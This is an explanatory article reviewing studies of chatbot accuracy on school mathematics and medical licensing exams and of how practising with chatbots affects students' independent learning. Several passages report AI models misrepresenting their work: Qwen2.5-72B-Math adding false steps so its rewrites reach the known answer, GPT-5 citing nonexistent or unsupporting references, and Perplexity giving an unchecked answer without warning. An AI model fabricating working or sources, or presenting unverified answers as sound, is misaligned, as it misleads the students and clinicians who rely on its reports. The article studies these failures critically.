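Part of the trouble is that a correct solution may use a different method from the student's. In one of the researchers' examples, the student needs six steps and introduces an unknown, while the reference solution has three steps and no unknown, so their steps don't correspond. The researchers therefore had the models first rewrite the student's solution correctly, keeping the student's method, and then compare the two versions. This raised Llama 3 70B's score from 50% to 61% on the easier set, but GPT-4o's by only one point.

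Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model built for solving mathematics problems, found fewer student errors when given more help. In the easier set, it found 45% of the errors without a correct solution, 30% with one, and 19% with its own rewritten version of the student's solution. Its rewrites often kept the student's mistake and added false steps later so that the ending matched the known answer.

The type of mistake also mattered. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much later in the student's working than it really was. A student who followed this advice would correct a calculation and keep the misunderstanding. Srivatsa and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so their paper does not show how well current models do.

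Chatbots can also mark correct answers as wrong. In KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, the reporter Jill Barshay describes giving Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, her answer to a high school algebra problem with negative exponents. It told her the answer was wrong. She knew it was right and typed it in three times before the chatbot agreed.

### Asking the same question ten times

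In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) tried to remove errors by repeated sampling. They took about 75 problems without figures from four textbooks and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to solve each one. Six students from a tutoring project at Berkeley checked the answers and the working, and rejected about a third of the solutions. Every rejected solution had both a wrong answer and wrong working, so on these problems an answer key alone would have caught all the bad explanations.

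The researchers then generated ten solutions to each problem, grouped them by final answer and kept the largest group. If two groups tied, they picked one at random.

| Subject | Problems | Error rate, one solution | Error rate, most common of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

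The percentages are rough because there are so few problems. The 13% in statistics is about three problems. The 2% figures represent less than one problem, which is possible because they are averages over the six checkers, who could break ties differently.

Why did the method work so much better in algebra than in statistics, when elementary algebra and statistics started from similar error rates? The probability that at least three of five independent runs are right is

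10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

where *p* is the probability that a single run is right. If *p* is 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. At 0.3, voting lowers the figure to about 16%, because it pushes each question towards whichever answer the model already favours.

How much voting helps on a whole exercise sheet therefore depends on how the errors are spread. If a chatbot has a 70% chance of getting each question right on any run, voting over five runs raises its expected score from 70% to 84%. If it always gets the same seven questions in ten right and the other three wrong, its score stays at 70% however many runs are used.

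Algebra was evidently closer to the first case, and some of the statistics problems were closer to the second. The algebra problems involved linear equations, where a slip can happen anywhere, so different runs tend to give different wrong answers. The right answer can then win with less than half of the votes, which helps it even more than the formula suggests. The statistics problems were about independent and mutually exclusive events, which beginners often confuse. A model that confuses them will probably do so in most runs and reach the same wrong answer each time. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Pardos and Bhandari don't break the errors down by type.

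A student can use the method by asking the same question several times, each time in a new chat. Within one chat, the earlier answers are part of the text the model continues, so the later answers are not independent of them.

The same paper tested whether ChatGPT's solutions help people learn. The researchers recruited adults online, and 274 of them completed a short test, five practice problems and the same test again. Those who could see ChatGPT's solutions during practice improved by 17 percentage points, those with hints from human tutors by 12, and those without hints by 2. The difference between ChatGPT and the tutors was not significant (p = 0.42). An earlier pilot by the same researchers, *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023), found larger gains with the tutors' hints, but many participants had started with scores near the maximum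 and had little room to improve.

These results show that correct worked solutions can teach, whoever writes them, but not that an unsupervised chatbot teaches as well as a tutor, because the researchers removed every incorrect solution before the participants saw it. The ChatGPT group also started with the lowest score, 44% compared with 53% for the tutors' group, and finished at 61% compared with 65%. Participants took the final test straight after practising, so it provides little evidence of what people can do later on their own. Researchers examined that in a field experiment with Turkish high school students who practised with GPT-4.

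### School mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Current models are much better at mathematics than those that failed in 2023. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. AI systems also proved research-level theorems that year. Ordinary examinations now give them little trouble. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking got full marks in mathematics on the University of Tokyo's 2026 entrance examination, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*. ChatGPT had failed the university's examinations in 2024.

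One of the most careful tests used South Korea's university entrance examination of November 2025. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) typed up all 46 questions within two hours of their release, so no model could have seen them in training. Models from the GPT-5 family scored 100 out of 100 in some set-ups, and several others scored above 97.

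Scores depended on the set-up and the topic, however. GPT-5's score rose from 82.6 to 100 as the researchers increased the amount of reasoning, which also made it generate four or five times as much text. Models did better with typed questions than with images of them, and they did worst in calculus, especially on the hardest questions. A student who photographs a calculus problem and uses a low-reasoning setting faces all three disadvantages.

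The examination of November 2026 shows how much the choice of product can matter. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, uploaded the question papers to three chatbots and checked their answers against the official key:

| Chatbot | Correct | Wrong | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (paid) | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity (free) | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT (free) | 32 | 2 | 12 |

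This was a newspaper's informal test that ran each chatbot once, with different settings, so it can't rank the companies. But many students use free versions, and these left some questions unanswered that the paid one answered. ChatGPT at least marked 12 answers as unconfirmed instead of guessing. Perplexity left open a question about the graph of a function because it could not recover the graph from the file. Perplexity's one wrong answer was the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism. It gave no warning with that answer, but when Jung asked about it, the chatbot replied that it had submitted the answer without completing a reliable calculation.

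Handwriting causes a separate problem for students who photograph their work and ask a chatbot to correct it. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) compared how models and humans marked photographed work from two university courses. Accuracy was high overall, but 87% of the best model's errors came from misreading the student's handwriting. If a chatbot reads a 7 as a 1, it may reject a correct solution and give an explanation that would make sense for the misread number.

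Such misreadings can easily go unnoticed. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) tested models on more than 1,300 handwritten solutions from a university course and compared the models' transcriptions with expert-verified ones. It found many recognition errors that grading results alone would not have revealed, because a grade often depends on only part of the page. A student can check for such errors by having the chatbot type out the handwritten solution before commenting on it, then comparing the two versions.

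Even a correct solution can leave out what the student needs. In *ChatGPT 5.2 i finansijska matematika*, Vučićević, Svičević and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a Serbian university test in financial mathematics, with one attempt at each problem. It scored 19 out of 23, and 15 of the 40 students scored higher. Its method was sound on all six problems, but it lost marks, as a student would have, because it had trouble with rounding, did not work out every period of a loan repayment plan, and left out a graph.

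Students can get a chatbot to teach more by changing their prompts. Schorcht, Buchholtz and Baumanns argue in *Prompt the problem* that a correct solution is not enough, because students should learn strategies they can use on other problems. They had human raters score 1,080 GPT solutions to three problems. Prompts that told the model to lay out its reasoning, or to ask the user questions, improved the parts of the solutions that show how to solve a problem, such as trying a strategy or reflecting on the result. They did not significantly improve the content, such as correctness. Getting students to write such prompts is difficult, since most of the Finnish students went back to their old habits soon after their teacher had shown them how.

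## Nephrology and internal medicine questions put to reasoning models

Reasoning models have become very good at school mathematics, but medical questions also depend heavily on facts. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026) examined where newer models improve most, using 209 questions on kidney disease from ten yearly tests that Japanese specialists take to renew their certification.

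The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with its later reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers sorted the questions into recall, interpretation (making sense of the information given) and problem-solving (using that information to solve a specific problem).

### How much of the higher-order gap is left

| Model | Recall (108 questions) | Interpretation (56) | Problem-solving (45) | Last two combined (101) |
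|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 76.8% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on higher-order questions (interpretation and problem-solving) than on recall questions, and GPT-5 scored 3 points lower. The samples are too small to show that the gap shrank. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's gap runs from about 12 points worse on higher-order questions to 6 points better, so it could be as large as GPT-4o's. GPT-5 did do better than GPT-4o at every level, and it answered 11 more of the 45 problem-solving questions correctly.

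GPT-5 scored highest on problem-solving, with 41 out of 45 correct, but one more mistake would have lowered that score to 88.9%, the same as its score on recall. Its four mistakes on problem-solving are too few to show what kind of problem it still gets wrong. The question labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the two researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed at first.

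Sorting the same questions a second way gives better evidence that the gap is shrinking. GPT-4o scored 8.6 points lower on questions about a patient than on general ones, and GPT-5 only 1.6 points lower. Kitano and colleagues found that GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o was significantly larger on the patient questions (p = 0.007). They ran six such tests, three for each company, and this result is still narrowly significant after correcting for the number of tests. The other significant result, that Google's reasoning model gained less on interpretation than on recall (p = 0.026), is not significant after that correction.

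These results do not show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the researchers compared older models with newer ones that also differ in size and training. They did not test the same model with and without reasoning.

Other tests of GPT-5 are also inconclusive. On two Polish specialist exams, its accuracy did not differ significantly between clinical and other questions. *Assessment of the Ability of the ChatGPT-5 Model* (2025) reports that it answered 76.5% of questions correctly in endocrinology, and *Comparison of GPT-5 Responses With the Official Results* (2025) reports 80.8% in child psychiatry. In *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*, Takeshita, Kawazu and colleagues (2026) sorted 149 questions from a Japanese exam for dental radiologists into recall, interpretation and problem-solving. GPT-5 correctly answered 77.3% of the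 recall questions and five of the eight interpretation questions. The researchers found no problem-solving questions, so a model could pass this exam on recall alone.

In *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, Muasher-Kerwin, Hughes and Sanatizadeh (2026) tested GPT-5 on 300 questions in physical therapy, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology. They reported that it was weakest at evaluative reasoning, but their counts don't quite support this. Across the three subjects, GPT-5 correctly answered 25 of 32 evaluative questions (78%) and 54 of 70 inferential questions (77%), which ask for a conclusion from evidence. In occupational therapy, it did best on evaluative questions. A chi-square test on the combined counts shows no significant difference between the five types of reasoning (p = 0.13).

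In *Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models*, accuracy on pharmacy questions fell from 86.7% at the "remember" level to 65.6% at "analyse". But these figures combine GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 with the much older GPT-3.5, and another 14.4% of the "analyse" answers were partly right. Completely wrong answers were more common at "apply" (25.6%) than at "analyse" (20.0%).

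### Facts that hold in only one country

All four models in the nephrology test missed the same 15 questions. When Kitano and colleagues reviewed them, they found that many depended on Japanese guidelines or statistics. They did not say how many, but they described four:

- **Blood pressure:** The models treated obesity as a major risk factor, as international standards do. The Japanese guidelines of 2019 do not use it to sort patients into risk groups.
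- **Anaemia:** Anaemia usually worsens as kidney disease advances, and the models answered accordingly. A Japanese survey found that about half of patients with advanced disease who were not on dialysis still reached their haemoglobin target.
- **Cancer:** The models relied on general cancer statistics. In Japanese records, cancers of the urinary and genital organs are the most common kind among men on dialysis.
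- **Heart disease:** The models knew that controlling blood pressure matters, but not that a large Japanese study attributed about 40% of cardiovascular deaths to high blood pressure.

These are failures of recall, like GPT-4's omission of the two-year rule in its psychosomatic diagnosis. More reasoning may not prevent them. In the anaemia question, for example, reasoning sensibly from the general trend leads to the wrong answer. Korean rules on blood transfusion caused similar trouble in Jung and colleagues' test.

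The Japanese language is a less likely cause. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* (2026) reports that five recent models scored between 79% and 93% on two anaesthesiology exams in Polish. A review that Kitano and colleagues cite found that translating questions into English did not improve GPT-4's results.

Checking one chatbot against another offers little protection from such errors. GPT-5 answered 26 questions wrong, and the other three models all failed on 15 of those too. At least one model was right on each of the other 11, but a student who consulted all four would still have had to work out which to believe. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had twelve models, most released in 2025 or 2026, vote on 3,076 medical questions. The majority answer was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the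 best single model.

When every model misses a question, the answer key may be wrong. The twelve models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested all missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys. After a second review that tried to defend each key, 65 of the 107 still appeared to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, or to have an equally good alternative. An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models it checks, so a doctor should confirm these judgements. In the Japanese examples, by contrast, kidney specialists could name the guideline or survey that supported the key.

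### The same questions with less and more reasoning

Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by comparing two modes of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. Instant mode replies quickly, while Thinking mode generates more intermediate text first. The researchers used 193 questions from an official sample paper for MRCP Part 1, an exam British doctors take on the way to becoming specialists in internal medicine. They put each question to each mode three times, on different days and in new chats.

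Instant got 549 of 579 answers right (94.8%) and Thinking 563 (97.2%), both far above the usual pass mark of about 62%. On one run through the exam paper, Instant would give about ten wrong answers and Thinking about five. Diyasena and colleagues see little practical benefit in the 2.4-point difference, but halving the errors would help a student without an answer key.

The researchers tested the difference between the modes in two ways and got different results. In their main test, they compared the modes question by question, counting a mode as correct if it was right in at least two of three trials. Both modes were correct on 183 questions and both were wrong on three. Of the remaining seven, only Thinking was correct on six and only Instant on one. If the modes were equally good, each of these seven questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven in either direction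 would have a probability of 16/128, or 0.125. With only seven such questions, only a 7–0 split could have been statistically significant.

The second test compared individual answers and accounted for the dependence among the three answers to each question. In this test, the odds of a correct answer were 1.92 times higher with Thinking (p = 0.014).

Diyasena and colleagues explain that majority scoring discards some differences. If Instant is right twice and Thinking three times, the question counts as a draw. This is true in principle, but their published totals imply that it happened on at most two questions. Instant made 30 errors on 12 questions and failed nine of them by the majority rule. The other three account for one error each, which leaves 27 errors for nine questions, so Instant must have got all nine wrong every time. The same reasoning gives the pattern for Thinking:

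| Trials answered wrongly | Questions, Instant | Questions, Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 3 |
| One | 3 | 7 |
| **Total wrong answers** | **30** | **16** |

The size of the differences therefore probably matters more. On the six questions that favoured Thinking, Instant was wrong in all three trials, while Thinking was right in at least two. The first test counts each of these questions as one win, whereas the second also considers the size of the win. But all 46 errors came from fewer than 20 questions, and the second test relies on approximations that work best with more data, so its p-value is only suggestive.

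The table also contradicts the paper's conclusion that Thinking was slightly more consistent. Thinking gave a mix of right and wrong answers on ten questions, while Instant did so on only three. Asking again would therefore have produced conflicting answers on most of the questions that gave Thinking trouble, but on few of those that gave Instant trouble.

### Forty-six errors and an answer that was "too trivial"

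Two reviewers compared each wrong answer with the official explanation, without knowing which mode had produced it. They looked for the first error in the reasoning and assigned it one of 15 types. Their agreement was good (kappa = 0.78).

| Error type | What goes wrong | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-conflicting hallucination | The answer misreads or contradicts the question | 9 | 3 |
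| Availability bias | A familiar diagnosis wins although a commoner one is likelier | 7 | 4 |
| Commission bias | The answer adds an unnecessary diagnosis, test or treatment | 4 | 2 |
| Confirmation bias | The explanation favours evidence for one diagnosis and discounts the rest | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoning hallucination | A step is missing or does not follow | 1 | 3 |
| Omission bias | The answer ignores a key detail | 3 | 0 |
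| Premature closure | The explanation settles on a diagnosis too early | 3 | 0 |
| Anchoring bias | Early information outweighs later evidence against it | 0 | 1 |
| Satisficing bias | An acceptable option wins over the best one | 0 | 1 |

Little can be concluded from the differences between the two columns, because Instant's nine misreadings come from three questions, each answered wrongly three times, and its omission and premature closure errors come from one question each.

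The reviewers did not classify any error as a false medical fact, an invented one or an outdated guideline, whereas factual errors and hallucinations were the largest group among GPT-3.5's wrong answers in Wu and Tsang's pathology test. Part of this change may come from how the reviewers coded the errors. "Availability bias" is a guess about why a model chose a familiar diagnosis, and another reviewer might have called some of these errors gaps in knowledge. The review *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 answered 412 questions in orthopaedics (bone and joint surgery). The researchers who ran that test attributed 52.5% of its errors to faulty clinical reasoning, a much broader category than any in the table.

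One of Thinking's errors shows how extra reasoning can do harm. The question was about how a drug had disturbed a patient's electrolytes (salts in the blood such as sodium and potassium). In its explanation, Thinking identified the correct mechanism but dismissed it as "too trivial" and looked for a more complicated one. It got the question wrong in two of three trials, while Instant chose the obvious answer and was right in two of three. This was the only one of the 193 questions on which Instant won by the majority rule, so such overthinking was rare.

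### Could the models have seen the questions before?

The Royal Colleges of Physicians publish the sample paper with answers and explanations, so GPT-5.2 may have been trained on it. Diyasena and colleagues think this unlikely, because readers must verify an email address and pass a check for human users, and because an earlier study found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised the paper. Neither argument is strong, since a candidate can copy questions into a public forum, and a check on GPT-4 is weak evidence about a model trained years later.

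A new exam gives better evidence. In *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training, two days after the questions became public. With high reasoning effort, it got 199 of 200 right. A panel of 51 doctors who teach candidates for the exam got 194, and the average candidate got about 131. An exam-preparation company paid for the study, but its own chatbot got only 171, so there is no obvious sign that the funding inflated the results. GPT-5.2 can evidently score this well without having seen the exact questions, although practice questions from earlier years probably help it.

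Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for memorisation more directly. They gave models the first half of each of 180 well-known exam questions and asked for the rest. If the models had stored the text, telling them which collection it came from should have helped, but it made almost no difference. This is evidence against word-for-word memorisation, though a model could still have learned the point of a question from a discussion of it.

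### Right answers with false references

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) tested how far the sources GPT-5 cites can be trusted. They asked it to answer 203 questions from the 2024 exam for American orthopaedic surgery trainees, with a brief reason and one reference for each answer. GPT-5 got 159 right (78.3%), compared with an average of 73% for fifth-year trainees.

One reviewer then checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 correct ones chosen at random. A reference counted as false if it did not seem to exist or did not support the claim. Twenty-two of the wrong answers (50%) had false references, compared with seven of the correct ones (15.9%).

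Singh and Chandrasekhar add these together and report that a third of GPT-5's references were false. But wrong answers made up half of their sample and only 22% of the exam. If 15.9% of all 159 correct answers had false references, that is about 25 answers. Adding the 22 wrong answers with false references gives 47 out of 203, or about 23%. This estimate relies on a sample of only 44 correct answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

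The same correction applies to questions with images. The paper reports that GPT-5 answered 44.7% of questions correctly with images and 54% without, but these figures come from the sample in which half the answers were wrong. Reweighting gives about 75% and 81%, close to the 71.6% and 79.8% in the larger orthopaedic test. The paper also finds textbooks more reliable than guidelines as sources, but this comparison is unreliable because it accounts for only 19 of the 29 false references.

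Checking a reference is still worthwhile. On the reweighted numbers, an answer with a false reference has about a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with about 14% for an answer with a sound one. A student who finds that a source doesn't exist therefore has reason to doubt the answer too, although slightly more than half of the answers with false references would be correct.

The reasoning behind correct answers was much better than the references, and it fully matched the official explanation in 42 of 44 cases. The reviewer did not score the reasoning behind wrong answers, so the study can't show whether a student could have told correct answers from wrong ones by their reasoning.

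Asking a chatbot how sure it is helps less than checking a source. On the Polish child psychiatry exam, GPT-5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged higher for correct answers, but it rated its confidence 5 on all of the first 33 questions and got six of them wrong.

### What the answer options hide

All of these exams were multiple-choice, but many of the questions students ask don't come with answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal put 2,576 questions to their twelve models with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model without them, fell from 89.8% to 65.9%.

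Lucky guesses explain only part of this. A model that answered 50.9% of the questions correctly and picked at random from four options on the rest would score about 63%, well below 82.3%. The options must also help models pick the right answer or rule out wrong ones. Something similar happens with people who know an exam well. The Spanish teachers answered all 24 image questions correctly without seeing the images.

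The fall in scores without answer options probably overstates the gaps in the models' knowledge, because some of the questions make no sense without them. One asks for "the true statement" about a milk tooth, and there are many true statements about any tooth. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the free-text answers against the key, so it may also have rejected reasonable alternatives. A veterinarian who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 49, but used the same key.

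A test that asks only for a diagnosis avoids much of this problem, since "What does this patient have?" is still a fair question without answer options. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On one set of skin cases, GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 84.8% when the options were removed.

Multiple-choice tests can still show which model is better. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) compared 23 models on questions about hospital records, and their scores with and without answer options correlated very strongly (about 0.95). A strong correlation means that the models ranked similarly in both formats, but their scores could still differ. The correlation would be perfect even if every model scored exactly 30 points lower without options.

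GPT-5.6 Luna came out in July 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger models, which may well do better on questions without answer options too. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, a news report on a study in *Nature Medicine*, says that Gemini got 97.4% on licensing questions but 79.3% on open-ended medical conversations. The 18-point difference is only a rough indication of how much room there was for improvement, because the two tests used different material and marking.

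Multiple-choice options can also hide a model's weakness on higher-order questions. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 in June 2023 and again in December 2024 on 191 practice questions for the British medical licensing exam. A doctor had sorted the questions into 130 that needed one step of reasoning and 61 that needed several, such as making a diagnosis and then choosing a treatment the patient can tolerate.

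| Date | Options shown? | One step | Several steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Yes | 90.0% | 83.6% | 6 points |
| June 2023 | No | 73.1% | 57.4% | 16 points |
| December 2024 | Yes | 93.1% | 95.1% | −2 points |
| December 2024 | No | 82.3% | 80.3% | 2 points |

In 2023, a researcher who tested GPT-4 only on questions with answer options would have seen less than half of the gap. By the end of 2024, the gap had nearly disappeared both with and without options, although GPT-4 still scored 11 to 15 points lower without them.

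The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 for the overall improvement without answer options, which would mean no evidence of any change. This must be an error, because GPT-4's total rose from 130 correct answers out of 191 to 156, and a net gain of that size would be significant no matter how the individual answers changed.

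## Turkish high school students who practised with GPT-4

A chatbot's exam scores measure how often it is right, but not what students can do on their own after practising with it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this from autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. Some students practised with GPT-4 and others with books and notes, and then all of them took an exam without help.

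### Three ways to practise

Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board, then students worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam. Every exam problem used the same concept as a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

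Only the practice period differed. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups:

- **No AI:** Students had their textbook and notes.
- **Plain chat:** Students also had a chat window running GPT-4, with instructions to help them solve the problem. It worked much like ordinary ChatGPT.
- **Tutor version:** Students had the same window, but its instructions included the teachers' correct solution and a list of common mistakes. They also told GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution.

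In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. Plain chat typically gave a solution to such questions. The tutor version asked what the student had tried, and its instructions covered the likely mistake of taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

The table shows the average score without AI, and that average plus the estimated effect of each chatbot.

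| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students who practised with plain chat scored 48% higher on the practice problems than the group without AI, and those who used the tutor version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain chat group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same.

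The 17% loss is relative and equals 5.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 points, so the loss could be small or severe. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports a simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance. It does not adjust for earlier grades or differences between teachers, and it gives a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. Both results are statistically significant, so there is better evidence that some harm occurred than of how large it was.

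Students with plain chat learned less than the others but did not think so, and those with the tutor version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. These are failures of self-reflection in Zimmerman's sense, but they are understandable, because students who have just solved more practice problems than usual have some reason to feel prepared.

### Misled by errors or out of practice

Plain chat could have lowered exam scores in two ways. Students might have learned something false from it, such as the wrong slope for the parallel line, or they might have copied a correct equation without learning how to find it.

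The first explanation is plausible because GPT-4 made many errors. Bastani and colleagues put each of the 57 practice problems to plain chat ten times, using the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" It was right 51% of the time. In 42% of answers the method was faulty, and in 8% the method was sound but the arithmetic was wrong. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The researchers then found that, during practice, students clearly did worse on problems where GPT-4 made more errors. Plain chat raised scores by an estimated 36 points on problems that GPT-4 always got right. On problems where GPT-4 always used a faulty method, students with plain chat scored about 9 points below those without AI.

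GPT-4's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its errors in method. Students who followed the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors, because they know arithmetic better than the new topic. The researchers take the similar effect as a sign that students were copying. That is reasonable, but a student could also follow the method carefully and still trust the chatbot's multiplication.

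If GPT-4's errors had misled students, those students should also have done worse on the matching exam problems. The researchers found that faulty methods had no significant effect on performance there, and arithmetic errors had only a marginal one (p < 0.1). They concluded that copying was the main cause of the loss.

Their estimates support this conclusion less firmly than it sounds. When GPT-4 made no errors on the practice problem, plain chat lowered the score on the matching exam problem by 3.5 points. A method that was always faulty lowered it by a further 2.9 points, and arithmetic that was always wrong by a further 9.9. At GPT-4's average error rates, the total loss is roughly

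3.5 + 0.42 × 2.9 + 0.08 × 9.9 ≈ 5.5 points

This is very close to the overall loss of 5.4. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the harm would remain if GPT-4 never made a mistake. But none of the three estimates is significant at the 5% level, so the true split could be quite different.

The part attributed to errors is doubtful for another reason. Students with the tutor version also did somewhat worse on exam problems where plain chat had used a faulty method during practice, even though their own chatbot had the correct solutions. So the error rate may partly reflect something else about those problems, such as how hard the topic was to learn.

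The chat records are better evidence of copying. In the last session, students asked for the answer in 36% of their first messages to plain chat and just repeated the question in another 26%. They asked for help in only 9%. Copying could explain why faulty methods had so little apparent effect on exam results, since a student who doesn't read the method can't learn it. A conscientious student who reads it may be more likely to be misled.

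The tutor version changed two things at once. It had the correct solutions, which removed most errors, and it withheld them from students, which made copying difficult. Either change could have prevented the loss. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed a fourth group whose chatbot had the correct solutions and gave them to anyone who asked.

The tutor version also did not improve exam scores, despite more than doubling practice scores. One possible reason is that it had instructions to say whether a student's answer was correct. By the last session, the most common first message was an attempted answer. Some students were probably working the problem out, but others may have submitted guesses until the chatbot accepted one.

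### A chatbot with all the right answers

A later study included something close to the missing group. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems and a GPT-5 assistant that already had each problem and its solution. Participants could get the correct answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the assistant was removed without warning, and participants were given three more to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

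In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. After this exclusion and an attention check, 97% of the AI group remained but only 74% of the control group, so the control group had lost more of its weakest members.

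The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI at the start. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (p = 0.019). The fair estimate of the harm is therefore about 6 percentage points, not 17. It still matters because chatbot errors can't explain it.

Participants also said how they had used the assistant:

| Group | Participants | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
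|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the available AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not. Those who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group, although both had worked without AI. They were probably more motivated or more capable, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. The four groups did about equally well on the three problems at the start, but those may have been too easy to reveal such differences.

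Liu and colleagues argue that AI also makes people less persistent. If a chatbot solves every problem in seconds, ordinary effort may start to feel unreasonably slow, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The evidence for this is weaker than for the fall in performance. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was clearer, at 8% to 1%. Some people may also have skipped because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, in which case their skipping would be weak evidence of how persistent they would be the next day. All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately.

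A more accurate chatbot would be less likely to teach students false methods, but students who copied from it would still miss out on practice. They might even copy more, since they would have little reason to check a chatbot that is nearly always right. However, the Turkish students copied heavily from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, which suggests that many students may copy regardless of accuracy.

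The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning effects between model versions, although GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. This is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, since most of the tasks may have been easy enough for both models.

### Better essays without more knowledge

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* used logs of page views, clicks and keystrokes to record how students regulated their work. The experiments with mathematics and reading measured results but did not record this. Fan and colleagues had 117 university students read about the future of education and write an essay in English, their second language. After two hours, the students had another hour to revise it. They were randomly assigned to revise with GPT-4, a human writing expert, a set of automatic writing checks or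 no extra help.

Essays revised with GPT-4 improved by about two points more than those in each of the other groups. However, the groups did not differ significantly in what they had learned about the topic or in how well they could apply it to healthcare on a test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to give advice and not write the essay, but they saw some students paste in its example sentences, so the improved essays are weak evidence that the students became better writers.

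The logs only partly support the idea of "metacognitive laziness". Students with GPT-4 centred their revision on the chatbot, while students without help went back to the reading materials more often. But the GPT-4 group checked the task instructions and marking criteria more often than the group without help, and planned and monitored about as much. Only the automatic checks led to significantly more evaluation, probably because they directed students to the criteria. The researchers acknowledge that they had no established measure of laziness.

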